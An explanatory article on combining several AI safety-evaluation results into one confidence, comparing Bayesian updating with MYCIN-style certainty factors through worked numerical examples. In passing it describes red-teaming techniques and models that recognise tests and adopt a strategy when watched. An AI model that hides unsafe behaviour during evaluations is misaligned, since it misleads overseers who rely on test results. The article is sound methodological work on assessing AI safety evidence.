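# Combining dependent evaluation results into one confidence: certainty factors and Bayesian updating

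## Several evaluation results, one claim and one number

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For an AI model, the evidence often consists of several evaluation results that bear on one claim, such as "the model is safe to deploy within the stated scope". Two methods combine these results into a single number for how strongly they support the claim. Bayesian updating applies the ordinary rules of probability. The certainty-factor calculus, which the builders of a medical computer program devised in the 1970s, replaces most of the probabilities with one weight per piece of evidence. Both are simple to apply to unrelated results. But evaluations of the same AI model are often related, because the same people, test material or quirk of the model can affect several of them. Three good results may then support the claim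 little more than one would.

### Why a safety case needs a confidence

Safety cases began in heavy industry. The United Kingdom formally introduced them for nuclear power in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and car making, healthcare and high-rise building later adopted them. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) turned to them recently. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research agenda in 2024. In September 2026 OpenAI still called them an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and conceded that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, 2026, lists safety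 cases among the processes the company has introduced.

Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for relying too much on tests at the point of deployment. They argue that aircraft engines are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout development, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the safety argument. If they are right about current practice, an AI safety case puts more weight on its test results than an aviation case would, so a mistake in combining those results matters more.

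The top claim of a safety case is usually a yes-or-no statement. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) give the example "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". They point out that nobody can assert this without reservation, so whoever decides on deployment is left wondering how likely it is to be true. Confidence is the probability an assessor assigns to the claim being true, and doubt is one minus confidence. Barrett and colleagues compare the assessor to a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, and the record is a fair guide to the future, the forecaster can state 95% confidence in this one.

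A figure like this can help a developer decide when it has done enough safety work, and it shows which doubts matter most. Car and aircraft makers can consult published engineering standards to find out how much assurance a given level of risk requires, but frontier AI has no such standard, so each developer has to decide for itself.

There are reasonable arguments against quantifying confidence at all. Barrett and colleagues found credible numbers difficult to obtain. Bloomfield and Rushby, whose assurance method Barrett and colleagues applied, advise caution with absolute figures and would use them mainly for less critical systems. That is a problem for AI, where the gravest harms are the ones people most want to rule out. Still, anyone who releases a model has in effect judged the confidence high enough, and writing down the figure and how it was calculated lets someone else look for the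 weak step. The way the results are combined is worth checking separately, because it can be wrong even when every input is sound. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that even correct research could be wrongly aggregated into an overconfident assessment.

### The evidence: benchmarks, red teams and audits

To evaluate a model, researchers typically give it a series of questions or scenarios and analyse the responses. Some evaluations measure the model's capabilities, some test for bad behaviour, and others assess the company's safety protocols (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. In red-teaming, people or programs try to get past a model's safeguards. Common techniques include misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning (Kumari, *As AI scrutiny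 grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*).

OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside auditors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will examine whether selected models could covertly work against their developers. METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.

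How much any single result reveals is disputed. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, separates that difficulty from the "aggregation question" of whether several different sources together justify a decision to deploy. Answering that question requires weighting each source and accounting for how the sources depend on one another.

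### Odds, likelihood ratios and independence

Bayesian updating is easiest to follow in odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a confidence of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, and even odds mean a confidence of 0.5. The prior is the confidence before the evidence comes in: an assessor who thinks half of all comparable models are safe starts from even odds. The posterior is the confidence afterwards. One multiplication leads from prior to posterior:

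$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If a safe model is twice as likely as an unsafe one to produce a clean report, the ratio is 2. A clean report then changes even odds to 2 to 1, which is a posterior probability of about 0.67 that the model is safe.

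Kaur works this out for a benchmark of 520 prompts on which a model gives no harmful answer. Suppose an unsafe model would answer harmfully once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one once in 2,000. Kaur divides the unsafe model's probability of giving no harmful answer by the acceptable model's and gets 0.77. Inverted so that numbers above 1 favour the claim, the likelihood ratio is 1.3, which would move an assessor at even odds from 50% to about 56%. If the two rates are instead one in 100 and one in 200, the same result has a ratio of nearly 14 and moves the assessor to 93%. The strength of the evidence depends on how much less often an unsafe model would have produced the result. If a red team breaks into safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure to break into a model is no evidence of whether that model is safe, however high the team's usual success rate.

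Combining more than one result adds a further condition, conditional independence. Two results are conditionally independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning one result gives no more information about the other. Two laboratories that test an unsafe model with unrelated prompts and unrelated graders come close to this, because a miss by the first does not make a miss by the second more likely. Conditionally independent results can still agree. Across many models, clean results tend to occur together because safe models tend to pass everything, and that agreement is the reason for testing. The condition is violated if results still tend to occur together among models that are all safe, or among models that are all unsafe.

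A common cause is a factor other than the claim's truth that affects several results at once, such as a faulty grading program that both the benchmark team and the red team use. The material OpenAI gives its four outside assessors could be a less obvious common cause. Depending on the evaluation, they receive model checkpoints, training and evaluation data, and technical documentation, so an error in shared material could affect more than one report.

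The model itself can also be a common cause of the results. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. Kaur considers a model that adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested. The results then provide evidence only through that strategy, which limits the total evidence however many evaluations are added.

### Supporting results and steps that must all hold

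Safety cases combine probabilities in two quite different situations, and the arithmetic for one gives nonsense in the other.

Barrett and colleagues examine a claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. For that to hold, monitoring must detect the attack within one day, staff must revise the safety case within five, and the shutdown must follow within one more. If these steps are independent, their probabilities multiply, so each added step that is less than certain lowers the total. The paper's illustrative confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.43, which falls to about 0.2 once the assessor also counts doubts about the reasoning that links the steps. For the total to reach 95%, each of the seven components in this small fragment of the argument would need a confidence of about 99.3%.

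Supporting results each give a separate reason to believe the same claim, as when a benchmark and a red-team exercise both test for dangerous cyber ability. If the red team never reports, the benchmark still provides some support, and if the red team's report is clean, confidence should normally go up. Multiplying two confidences of 0.8 to get 0.64 would treat the second favorable result as a reason for doubt. Barrett and colleagues allow for this structure with a "confidence-building block", in which two sub-claims jointly justify more confidence than either does alone, provided that they rely on sufficiently different underlying mechanisms.

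Dependence also has opposite effects in the two situations. Suppose one capable team, with one budget, runs the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown. The three steps will tend to succeed or fail together, so the chance that all of them hold is higher than the product of their probabilities. In the extreme, it equals the probability of the weakest step, 0.6 instead of 0.43. Assuming independence in this case errs on the side of caution. Now suppose one faulty grader scores both the benchmark and the red-team exercise. If the grader misses an unsafe model on one test, it will probably miss it on the other, so the second clean result adds less evidence than it seems to, and assuming independence makes the assessor overconfident.

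The problem of combining dependent evaluation results concerns only results that support the same claim. In a full safety case, that claim is usually one step in a longer argument. The combined confidence from the evaluations is then multiplied by the confidence in the other steps, so overstating it also overstates the confidence in the final conclusion.

### MYCIN and the shortage of probabilities

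Certainty factors come from MYCIN, an expert system developed at Stanford in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and their treatment. Its knowledge consisted of if-then rules that its builders obtained from medical specialists. Buchanan and Shortliffe recall in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* (1984) that the specialists kept using phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to", so the rules needed weights. The builders first tried probabilities and Bayes' rule, which were then standard in diagnostic programs, but gave them up.

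Bayesian updating was difficult to use because it required estimates of so many probabilities. Ten yes-or-no findings can occur in 1,024 combinations, so describing how they occur together takes 1,023 probabilities for each disease. Assuming conditional independence would cut that to ten, but a physician may have no grounds for the assumption. A certainty factor is a single number from -1 to 1 that measures how much a piece of evidence changes belief in a claim, and MYCIN needed one for each conclusion of a rule. When MYCIN had about 500 rules, all but about 60 had certainty factors. Buchanan and Shortliffe report that some of the team preferred a single number to a theoretically sounder scheme that would have required two or more expert estimates per rule.

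When a MYCIN rule required several conditions to hold together, the program used the weakest one, while separate rules for the same conclusion each added support. The program's decisions were good enough that its builders left known theoretical flaws uncorrected. That success supports using certainty factors in a safety case less than it may seem to, because the decision-maker there wants the number itself, whereas MYCIN had to identify a group of leading suspects for treatment. Buchanan and Shortliffe accept that there would have been reason to doubt the method if the program had needed a single best diagnosis.

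### Three clean results

A small invented example with fixed numbers lets us try both methods on the same evidence. The claim is that an AI model is safe to deploy within the stated scope, and the prior confidence, before any testing, is 0.5. The developer runs a benchmark, a red team writes a report and an outside body carries out an audit. None of the three finds a problem.

If the model is safe, each of the three evaluations comes back clean with probability 0.9, because graders and auditors sometimes raise a false alarm. If the model is not safe, each still comes back clean with probability 0.26, an average over unsafe models that recognise a test and unsafe models that do not. Real evaluations would differ in both probabilities, but using the same figures for all three means that any difference between the answers comes from the method or from an assumption about dependence.

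Fully describing three yes-or-no results takes seven probabilities for a safe model and seven for an unsafe one, but the case gives only three of each. Out of 100 unsafe models, about 26 would pass the benchmark, 26 the red-team exercise and 26 the audit. These might be the same 26 models, or the three groups might hardly overlap. The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.26 are consistent with either. How confident should an assessor be that the model is safe after three clean results?

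## Scoring a single result as a certainty factor or a likelihood ratio

An assessor has to score each clean result before combining three of them. In the worked case, safe models pass a benchmark at a rate of 0.9 and unsafe models at 0.26, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 3.46 and raises confidence that a model is safe from 0.5 to 0.776. The certainty factor for the same result depends on which of its two definitions is used. At even odds, the original definition gives 0.552 and the revised one gives 0.711.

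### The original definition

Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan published the original definition of the certainty factor in *A Model of Inexact Reasoning in Medicine* (1975). They started from the observation that an expert who gave 0.7 for a conclusion would refuse to give 0.3 against it. That refusal would be a mistake if the 0.7 were a probability, because the probabilities of a statement and its opposite must add up to 1. Shortliffe and Buchanan instead took the 0.7 to measure how much the findings supported the conclusion, and findings can support a conclusion to that degree without supporting its opposite at all.

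They therefore measured support for and against a claim separately. If a result raises confidence, its measure of belief (MB) is

$$MB = \frac{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{result}) - P(\text{claim})}{1 - P(\text{claim})}$$

and its measure of disbelief (MD) is zero. If the result lowers confidence, MB is zero and

$$MD = \frac{P(\text{claim}) - P(\text{claim} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{claim})}$$

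The certainty factor is MB minus MD.

MB is the share of the existing doubt that a result removes. The clean benchmark cuts doubt from 0.5 to 0.224, a reduction of 55.2%, so its CF is 0.552. The same formulas give -0.552 for the opposite claim, that the model is not safe. Evidence for a claim counts equally against its opposite, so the two numbers need not add up to 1, which explains the expert's refusal.

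The trouble is that the CF changes with the prior. J. Barclay Adams, a researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, used an equivalent form of MB that shows why. As Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, wrote it, with the terms rearranged:

$$MB = 1 - \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim false})}{P(\text{result})}$$

The denominator is the rate at which all models, safe and unsafe, produce the result. If half of all models are safe, 58% of all models pass the benchmark and a clean result has a CF of 0.552. If four in five are safe, 77% pass and the CF rises to 0.663. If only one in five is safe, the CF drops to 0.330. Two assessors who agree on how often safe and unsafe models pass could therefore record different CFs for the same clean result, only because one trusted the developer more.

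This did little harm in MYCIN's main task, identifying an organism. Buchanan and Shortliffe explain in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that when many organisms are possible, each has a small prior, so its CF is close to its posterior probability. For example, an organism that goes from 0.01 to 0.5 gets a CF of 0.495. But they acknowledge that MYCIN also used CFs for yes-or-no questions, where one of the two answers must have a prior of at least 0.5. Whether a safety claim is true is also a yes-or-no question.

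### A large change is not a high probability

MYCIN also used CFs to rank hypotheses, and Adams showed that this could put them in the wrong order. If the evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9, it removes half of the doubt, so the CF is 0.5. If the same evidence raises the probability of another from 0.2 to 0.8, it removes three quarters of the doubt, so the CF is 0.75. The second hypothesis then ranks higher even though it is less probable. Adams called this undesirable and noted that assuming equal priors would avoid it.

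A developer comparing two candidate models could make the same mistake. If confidence that the model was safe started at 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second, the evaluations might raise confidence in the second far more and still leave it less likely to be safe. Likelihood ratios have the same problem. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 takes a ratio of 2.25, and going from 0.2 to 0.8 takes a ratio of 16. Any score for the evidence alone will favour the hypothesis that gained more, because it leaves out the prior confidence.

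The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the two sides of this distinction "firmness" and "relevance" confirmation. Firmness is how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence, and relevance is whether the evidence made it more probable. A positive test for a very rare disease confirms the disease in the relevance sense, though the patient probably still does not have it. A decision to deploy depends on the posterior, so a CF cannot support the decision until someone also states a prior.

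A poorly worded question can easily elicit the wrong quantity from an expert. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 2013; first presented in 1985) gives two examples of the phrases people used to obtain CFs: "Given E how strongly do you believe in H?" and "How strongly does E confirm H?" Read literally, the first asks for a posterior and the second for the change in belief due to E. An assessor with a prior of 0.8 would answer 0.93 to the first after a clean benchmark. Recording that answer as a CF would attribute the assessor's earlier trust in the model to the benchmark.

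### Heckerman's redefinition

David Heckerman, then at Stanford, found that the original definition also makes the final confidence depend on the order of the evidence. Take a claim with a prior of 0.4, one result with a CF of 0.7 and another with a CF of -0.5. If the assessor applies the favourable result first, confidence rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.41. If the assessor applies the unfavourable result first, confidence falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76. The order matters because a favourable result moves confidence by a fraction of its distance to 1, an unfavourable result moves it by a fraction of its distance to 0, and each move changes both distances.

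Heckerman kept the properties that Shortliffe and Buchanan had wanted, added a few, and dropped their formula. The order of the results must not matter. A CF of 0 must leave belief unchanged, a CF and its negative must cancel out, and the values 1 and -1 must mean proof and disproof. A result must also count the same regardless of what other evidence is already known. He then showed that any smooth function of prior and posterior with these properties must be a function of the likelihood ratio.

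Infinitely many functions qualify. The one that reproduces MYCIN's own rule for combining results, set out by Heckerman, in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, is, for a likelihood ratio L:

$$CF = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{1}{L} & \text{if } L \ge 1 \\[2ex] L - 1 & \text{if } L < 1 \end{cases}$$

For the clean benchmark L is 3.46, so the CF is 1 - 0.289, or 0.711. The prior does not appear in the calculation.

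The original CF is the proportion by which a favourable result lowers the probability that the claim is false, and the revised CF is the proportion by which it lowers the odds against the claim. The clean benchmark lowers those odds by 71.1% whether the prior is 0.5 (from 1 to 0.289) or 0.8 (from 0.25 to 0.072). The two definitions nearly agree when the prior is close to 1, because the probability that the claim is false is then small and almost equal to the odds against it.

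Heckerman's paper also uses another valid choice, (L - 1)/(L + 1), which gives 0.552 for the clean benchmark at any prior. This equals the original CF at even odds, which could mislead readers. Someone who found "CF 0.552" in a safety case and applied the formula that matches MYCIN would calculate a likelihood ratio of 2.23 when the assessor had meant 3.46. Printing the likelihood ratio next to the CF is safer. From here on, CF means the revised version, with 0.711 for each clean result.

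The original formula, known in philosophy as a "relative distance" measure of confirmation, still has defenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2010 paper by Crupi and Tentori in its favour. Part of its appeal is that it extends logical entailment to partial support. If one statement entails another, then the falsity of the second entails the falsity of the first, and the formula keeps this symmetry when the support is only partial.

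When combining evaluation results, though, it is more important that the assessor can score the benchmark without knowing what the red team found, provided the two results are conditionally independent. The encyclopedia includes a theorem that, among probabilistic measures of confirmation that meet two basic conditions, only functions of the likelihood ratio have this property. That seems a good enough reason to prefer the revised CF here, whatever the merits of the original as a theory of partial entailment.

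### How often would an unsafe model pass?

A likelihood ratio usually depends more on the estimated pass rate of unsafe models than on that of safe models. If unsafe models pass with probability 0.26, raising the pass rate of safe models from 0.8 to 1 only raises the likelihood ratio from 3.08 to 3.85. Changing the pass rate of unsafe models has a much larger effect, as the table shows for a safe model that passes with probability 0.9.

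| Probability that an unsafe model passes | Likelihood ratio | CF | Confidence, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 0.444 | 0.643 |
| 0.26 | 3.46 | 0.711 | 0.776 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 0.889 | 0.900 |
| 0.01 | 90 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

Even if safe models always passed, the CF here could not exceed 0.74, which is 1 minus the pass rate of unsafe models. Removing false alarms from a benchmark is useful for other reasons, but passing it still isn't strong evidence of safety if a quarter of unsafe models also pass.

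An assessor could skip both estimates and directly judge how much a clean result supports the claim. MYCIN's experts had to do something similar because its rules went from findings to diseases. Heckerman considers this a serious practical flaw, citing work by Tversky and Kahneman showing that people are usually most comfortable judging from cause to effect. Physicians, for example, would rather estimate how likely a symptom is given a disease than the reverse.

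One explanation, which Heckerman takes from Max Henrion, is that how often a disease produces a symptom is a stable property of the disease. How often the symptom indicates the disease also depends on how common the disease is and what else produces the symptom. In *A Backwards View for Assessment*, also a paper from the 1980s, Shachter and Heckerman (2013) give an example from programming. If we know which bug a small program contains, we know what kind of wrong output to expect, but if we see only the wrong output, several bugs might explain it. They recommend estimating in the easier direction, from cause to effect, and using Bayes' theorem to reverse the estimate.

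For evaluations, the probability of a test result given the state of the model is easier to estimate than the probability of the state given the result. A team can investigate how often an unsafe model would pass a benchmark by running the benchmark on models with known faults. The probability that a model that passed is safe also depends on how common safe models are, so it changes from developer to developer. Shachter and Heckerman point out that an estimate that stays constant from case to case saves work, since only the prior needs revising.

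I don't expect the pass rate of unsafe models to be as constant as a symptom rate in medicine. "Unsafe model" covers many different faults, and the mixture may change with each generation of models. Shachter and Heckerman suggest a technique that helps with such mixtures: add a variable to the probabilistic model, estimate each case separately and then average. The 0.26 in the worked case is such an average, over unsafe models that recognise a test and those that do not. It is easier to give a defensible figure for each group, and for the groups' relative sizes, than to guess the average directly.

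The preference for cause-to-effect judgements has exceptions. *A Knowledge Acquisition Tool for Bayesian-Network Troubleshooters* (2013) has experts in printer faults estimate the probability of each cause given the problem, because they have spent their working lives reasoning from problems to possible causes. They only have to consider a few causes at a time, with probabilities adding up to 1. So experience matters as well as direction, and AI evaluators have little experience of judging in either direction, since there are few models whose safety anyone has determined independently of the tests.

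If an assessor prefers to reason from the result to the claim, Heckerman suggests keeping the prior out by imagining that the claim starts at a probability of 0.5 and then stating a posterior given the result. A posterior of 0.776 means odds of 3.46 to 1. Because the imagined prior odds were even, 3.46 is also the likelihood ratio, and it gives the CF of 0.711. Heckerman warns that people tend to anchor on priors and to avoid extreme probabilities. Avoiding extremes can cause a large error in the likelihood ratio when a test is very good. If an unsafe model passes 1 time in 100 but the assessor estimates 5 in 100, the likelihood ratio drops from 90 to 18.

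The number should also reflect only the strength of the evidence. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, many of MYCIN's CFs combined probability with the costs and benefits of treatment. A rule for burned patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that often causes fatal infections and resists most common antibiotics, to make sure the program considered it. A CF could also reflect doubts about the rule itself. A value of 0.2 might mean a fairly exact increase in probability, or that the rule's author suspected a connection but was only 20% sure of it.

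Mixing these may be tolerable in a program that recommends drugs, since treating for a dangerous organism is often sensible even when it is improbable. In a safety case, it would hide information the decision-maker needs. The severity of a possible harm should affect how much confidence is required before deployment, but it does not affect how often an unsafe model passes a benchmark. It is better to state doubt about the pass rate as a range. If an assessor thinks the rate lies between 0.1 and 0.5, the CF lies between 0.889 and 0.444, which shows how uncertain the single figure of 0.711 is.

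MYCIN's team disagreed about how exactly to define a CF. In a 1976 email, Jan Aikins worried that a rigorous definition would invite disagreement from physicians elsewhere, who might then not want to use the program. In a safety case, such disagreement is useful. An outside reviewer can challenge the statement that 26% of unsafe models would pass and propose a test to check it, but would find it much harder to challenge a report that the evidence is "strongly suggestive".

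### Alarms and demonstrated failures

The same two estimates also give the score for an unfavourable result. In the worked case, a safe model fails the benchmark with probability 0.1 and an unsafe one with probability 0.74. The likelihood ratio is 0.135 and the CF is -0.865, so confidence that the model is safe falls from 0.5 to 0.119. A failure is stronger evidence than a pass, but it does not prove the model unsafe, because one safe model in ten would also fail.

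A single demonstrated failure can disprove a safety claim. Suppose the claim "safe to deploy within the stated scope" rules out any working method for making the model write attack code, and a red team finds one that anybody can repeat. This result could not occur if the claim were true, so the likelihood ratio is 0, the CF is -1, and confidence falls to 0 from any prior below 1. A clean result proves the claim only if an unsafe model could never pass the test. One red-team report can therefore outweigh a long list of passed benchmarks that an unsafe model could also have passed.

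Whether a failure refutes the claim depends on how the claim is worded. If the claim allows a certain rate of harm, a single failure is only evidence about that rate. In Kaur's 520-prompt example, an acceptable model gives one harmful answer in 2,000 prompts and an unsafe model gives one in 1,000, so the acceptable model has a 23% chance of giving at least one harmful answer, compared with 41% for the unsafe one. The likelihood ratio of seeing at least one is about 0.56, which lowers an assessor's confidence that the model is acceptable from 50% to 36%. A developer who wants failures to be decisive has to state in the claim what the model must never do.

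Assessors also have to count failures against a claim, because if a clean result raises confidence in it, the lack of one must lower it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a forensic psychiatrist who breaks this rule by taking a child's report of abuse as evidence of the father's guilt, when a denial would have been taken as evidence of guilt too. A developer would make the same mistake if it took a red team's failure to find flaws as evidence that the model is safe, and the discovery of serious flaws as evidence that its safety process works and the model is therefore safe. Repairing the flaws may well make the model safer, but the repaired model needs its own test results.

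### How precise the number has to be

An estimate like 0.26 is rough, so we want to know how much imprecision the method can tolerate. William Clancey and Greg Cooper tested this on MYCIN in 1979. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes how they repeatedly ran ten meningitis cases from an earlier evaluation of the program, each time rounding the CFs in the rules to a coarser scale. MYCIN stored CFs on a scale with 1,000 steps between 0 and 1. They cut this to ten intervals, then five, four, three and two. With two intervals, the only positive values left were 0.5 and 1.

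| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Nothing changed | Organisms changed, therapy did not | Organisms and therapy both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The program did not depend on fine distinctions between CFs. Even on the coarsest scale, which changed the list of suspected organisms in nine of the ten cases, seven patients would have received the same treatment. Ten cases are too few to conclude much from small differences, such as the slightly better match on organisms with four intervals than with five.

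Buchanan and Shortliffe give several reasons for this. MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short, so errors had few steps to grow over. Many conclusions rested on a single rule, so the program had no CFs to combine. One drug often works against several organisms, so a wrong diagnosis could still lead to the right prescription. Victor Yu, who wrote the meningitis rules, said in 1976 that the CFs did matter there. His rules gave small weights, such as 0.05 or 0.1, to many weak clinical signs, which had to add up before the program would act.

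A safety case with three evaluations of one claim is more like Yu's rules than like a conclusion that rests on a single rule. It also lacks the protection that broad-spectrum drugs gave MYCIN, at least when the decision-maker wants a confidence and not just a choice of action. In the worked case, one result has a CF of 0.711, and the correct confidence is 0.776. Rounding the CF to 0.7 on the ten-interval scale gives a confidence of 0.769, rounding it to 0.8 on the five-interval scale gives 0.833, and rounding it to 0.5 on the two-interval scale gives 0.667. All three results have the same CF here, so rounding shifts them all in the same direction.

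Rounding distorts strong evidence the most, because the CF scale compresses large likelihood ratios into a narrow range near 1. A CF of 0.9 corresponds to a ratio of 10, a CF of 0.98 to a ratio of 50 and a CF of 0.99 to a ratio of 100. On the ten-interval scale, any CF above 0.95 becomes 1, which stands for proof. If every safe model and 4% of unsafe models pass a test, a pass has a CF of 0.96. Rounding that to 1 would treat a pass as proof that the model is safe, even though some unsafe models also pass.

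## Combining results that are independent

In the worked example, the benchmark, red-team report and audit are all clean, each with a likelihood ratio of 3.46 and a CF of 0.711. If the three results are conditionally independent, Bayesian updating and the certainty-factor calculus give them the same combined weight. The combined likelihood ratio is 41.5, which raises confidence that the model is safe from 50% to 97.6%.

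### Multiplying ratios and combining CFs

An assessor who uses Bayes' rule in odds form multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of each result:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times L_1 \times L_2 \times L_3$$

MYCIN combined CFs two at a time. If two results bear on the same claim and have CFs of x and y, the combined CF is

$$CF = \begin{cases} x + y - xy & \text{if both are positive} \\[1ex] x + y + xy & \text{if both are negative} \\[1ex] \dfrac{x + y}{1 - \min(|x|, |y|)} & \text{if one is positive and one negative} \end{cases}$$

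Heckerman calls this the parallel-combination function. To add a third result, the assessor combines its CF with the CF for the first two. When both results are favourable, the second reduces the gap between the first CF and 1 by a fraction equal to its own CF. The benchmark's CF of 0.711 leaves a gap of 0.289, and the red team's CF of 0.711 reduces that gap by 71.1%, to 0.083.

The formula looks improvised, but it follows from Bayes' rule once CFs have Heckerman's revised meaning. A favourable result then has a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 - CF), and an unfavourable one has a ratio of 1 + CF. For two favourable results,

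$$L_1 L_2 = \frac{1}{(1-x)(1-y)}, \quad \text{so} \quad CF = 1 - \frac{1}{L_1 L_2} = 1 - (1-x)(1-y) = x + y - xy$$

and for two unfavourable ones,

$$L_1 L_2 = (1+x)(1+y), \quad \text{so} \quad CF = L_1 L_2 - 1 = x + y + xy$$

If x is favourable and y is not, the product of the ratios is (1 + y)/(1 - x). When that product is at least 1, the CF is 1 - (1 - x)/(1 + y) = (x + y)/(1 + y). When it is below 1, the CF is (1 + y)/(1 - x) - 1 = (x + y)/(1 - x). In both cases, the denominator is 1 minus the smaller of the two absolute values, as in MYCIN's formula. The formula is undefined only when one result proves the claim and the other disproves it, because it then divides zero by zero. One of the results must then be wrong, and no combining rule can correct that error.

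Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. According to Heckerman, the philosopher Charles Peirce noticed this in 1878 and called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the "weight of evidence". In natural logarithms, a clean result in the worked case adds 1.24 and an adverse result subtracts 2.00, so it takes two clean results to outweigh one adverse result.

### A CF of 0.976 is not a probability of 0.976

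The combined CF is the same for every assessor who accepts the pass rates, but the confidence also depends on the prior:

| Clean results | Likelihood ratio | CF | Confidence from a prior of 0.2 | From 0.5 | From 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.46 | 0.711 | 46.4% | 77.6% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 11.98 | 0.917 | 75.0% | 92.3% | 98.0% |
| 3 | 41.48 | 0.976 | 91.2% | 97.6% | 99.4% |

Three clean results give a CF of 0.976 and, starting from even odds, a confidence of 97.6%, but this match depends on the prior. At even odds, the CF is 1 - 1/L and the posterior is 1 - 1/(1 + L), so the two converge as L grows. After a single clean result, the CF is 0.711 and the posterior is 0.776. An assessor who thinks only one model in 20 is safe would have a confidence of 68.6% after three clean results, with the CF still at 0.976.

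### The original definition does not fit the rule

Under Shortliffe and Buchanan's original definition, each clean result has a CF of 0.552 at even odds. MYCIN's formula combines three of these into 0.910. But the true posterior is 97.6%, which is a CF of 0.953 under the same definition. An assessor who converted 0.910 back into a probability would get 95.5%, which leaves almost twice as much doubt as the evidence warrants.

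Adams derived MYCIN's formula from the original definition in 1976, but he had to assume that the results were independent in the whole population as well as among the cases where the hypothesis was false. For evaluations, independence in the whole population would mean that a model that passes the benchmark is no more likely than any other to pass the audit. This is false in the worked case, where 58% of all models pass each evaluation. If the results were independent in the whole population, 19.5% of models would pass all three, but 37.3% do, because safe models pass nearly everything.

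Adams also showed how tightly the assumption restricts the numbers. If two results are independent both in the whole population and among the cases where the hypothesis is true, then

$$P(\text{claim} \mid \text{both results}) = \frac{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{result 1}) \times P(\text{claim} \mid \text{result 2})}{P(\text{claim})}$$

In the worked case this is 0.776 × 0.776 / 0.5, or 1.20, which cannot be a probability. In Adams's example, a disease has a prior of 1 in 11 and one finding supports it with a measure of belief of 0.7. Any other favourable finding must then have a measure of belief below 0.04.

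A clean result also has the value 0.552 on Heckerman's alternative scale, (L - 1)/(L + 1), where two CFs x and y combine as (x + y)/(1 + xy). Three such results combine to 0.953, the correct value. Heckerman plotted this formula against MYCIN's for a first CF of 0.5, found that they never differed by more than a few percent, and treated the choice between them as minor. That seems right for ranking diseases, but the choice matters in a safety case, because a difference of a few hundredths near the top of the scale can halve or double the remaining doubt.

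Shimon Schocken reached a related conclusion by asking which problems the CF calculus can handle consistently with probability theory. In *On the Rational Scope of Probabilistic Rulebased Inference Systems*, Schocken (1987) calls a problem "weakly decomposable" if the probability of all the evidence together, given the hypothesis, equals the product of the separate probabilities, and "decomposable" if the same is true without assuming the hypothesis. His theorem is that the CF calculus has a rational interpretation if and only if the problem is weakly decomposable. An earlier version of the theorem, in *The Rational and Computational Scope of Probabilistic Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Schocken, 2013), required this equality only given the hypothesis, while the 1987 version also requires it given the hypothesis's negation.

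The "only if" half holds, but the "if" half holds with Heckerman's definition and not with the original one. The worked case is weakly decomposable for both the claim and its negation, yet the original definition gives 0.910 where it should give 0.953. This happens because, by Schocken's own lemmas, the formula for combining measures of belief matches the original definition of those measures only in decomposable problems.

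### Two clean results and an alarm

Suppose the benchmark and the red-team report are clean but the audit finds a problem. The adverse result has a likelihood ratio of 0.135 and a CF of -0.865. Bayes' rule gives a combined ratio of 3.46 × 3.46 × 0.135, or 1.62, which raises confidence that the model is safe from 50% to 61.8%.

The CF calculation first combines the two clean results into 0.917 and then adds the alarm:

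$$\frac{0.917 - 0.865}{1 - 0.865} = 0.382$$

A CF of 0.382 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.62. The order of the results doesn't affect the final CF. If the alarm comes second, the CF goes from 0.711 to -0.532 and then to 0.382.

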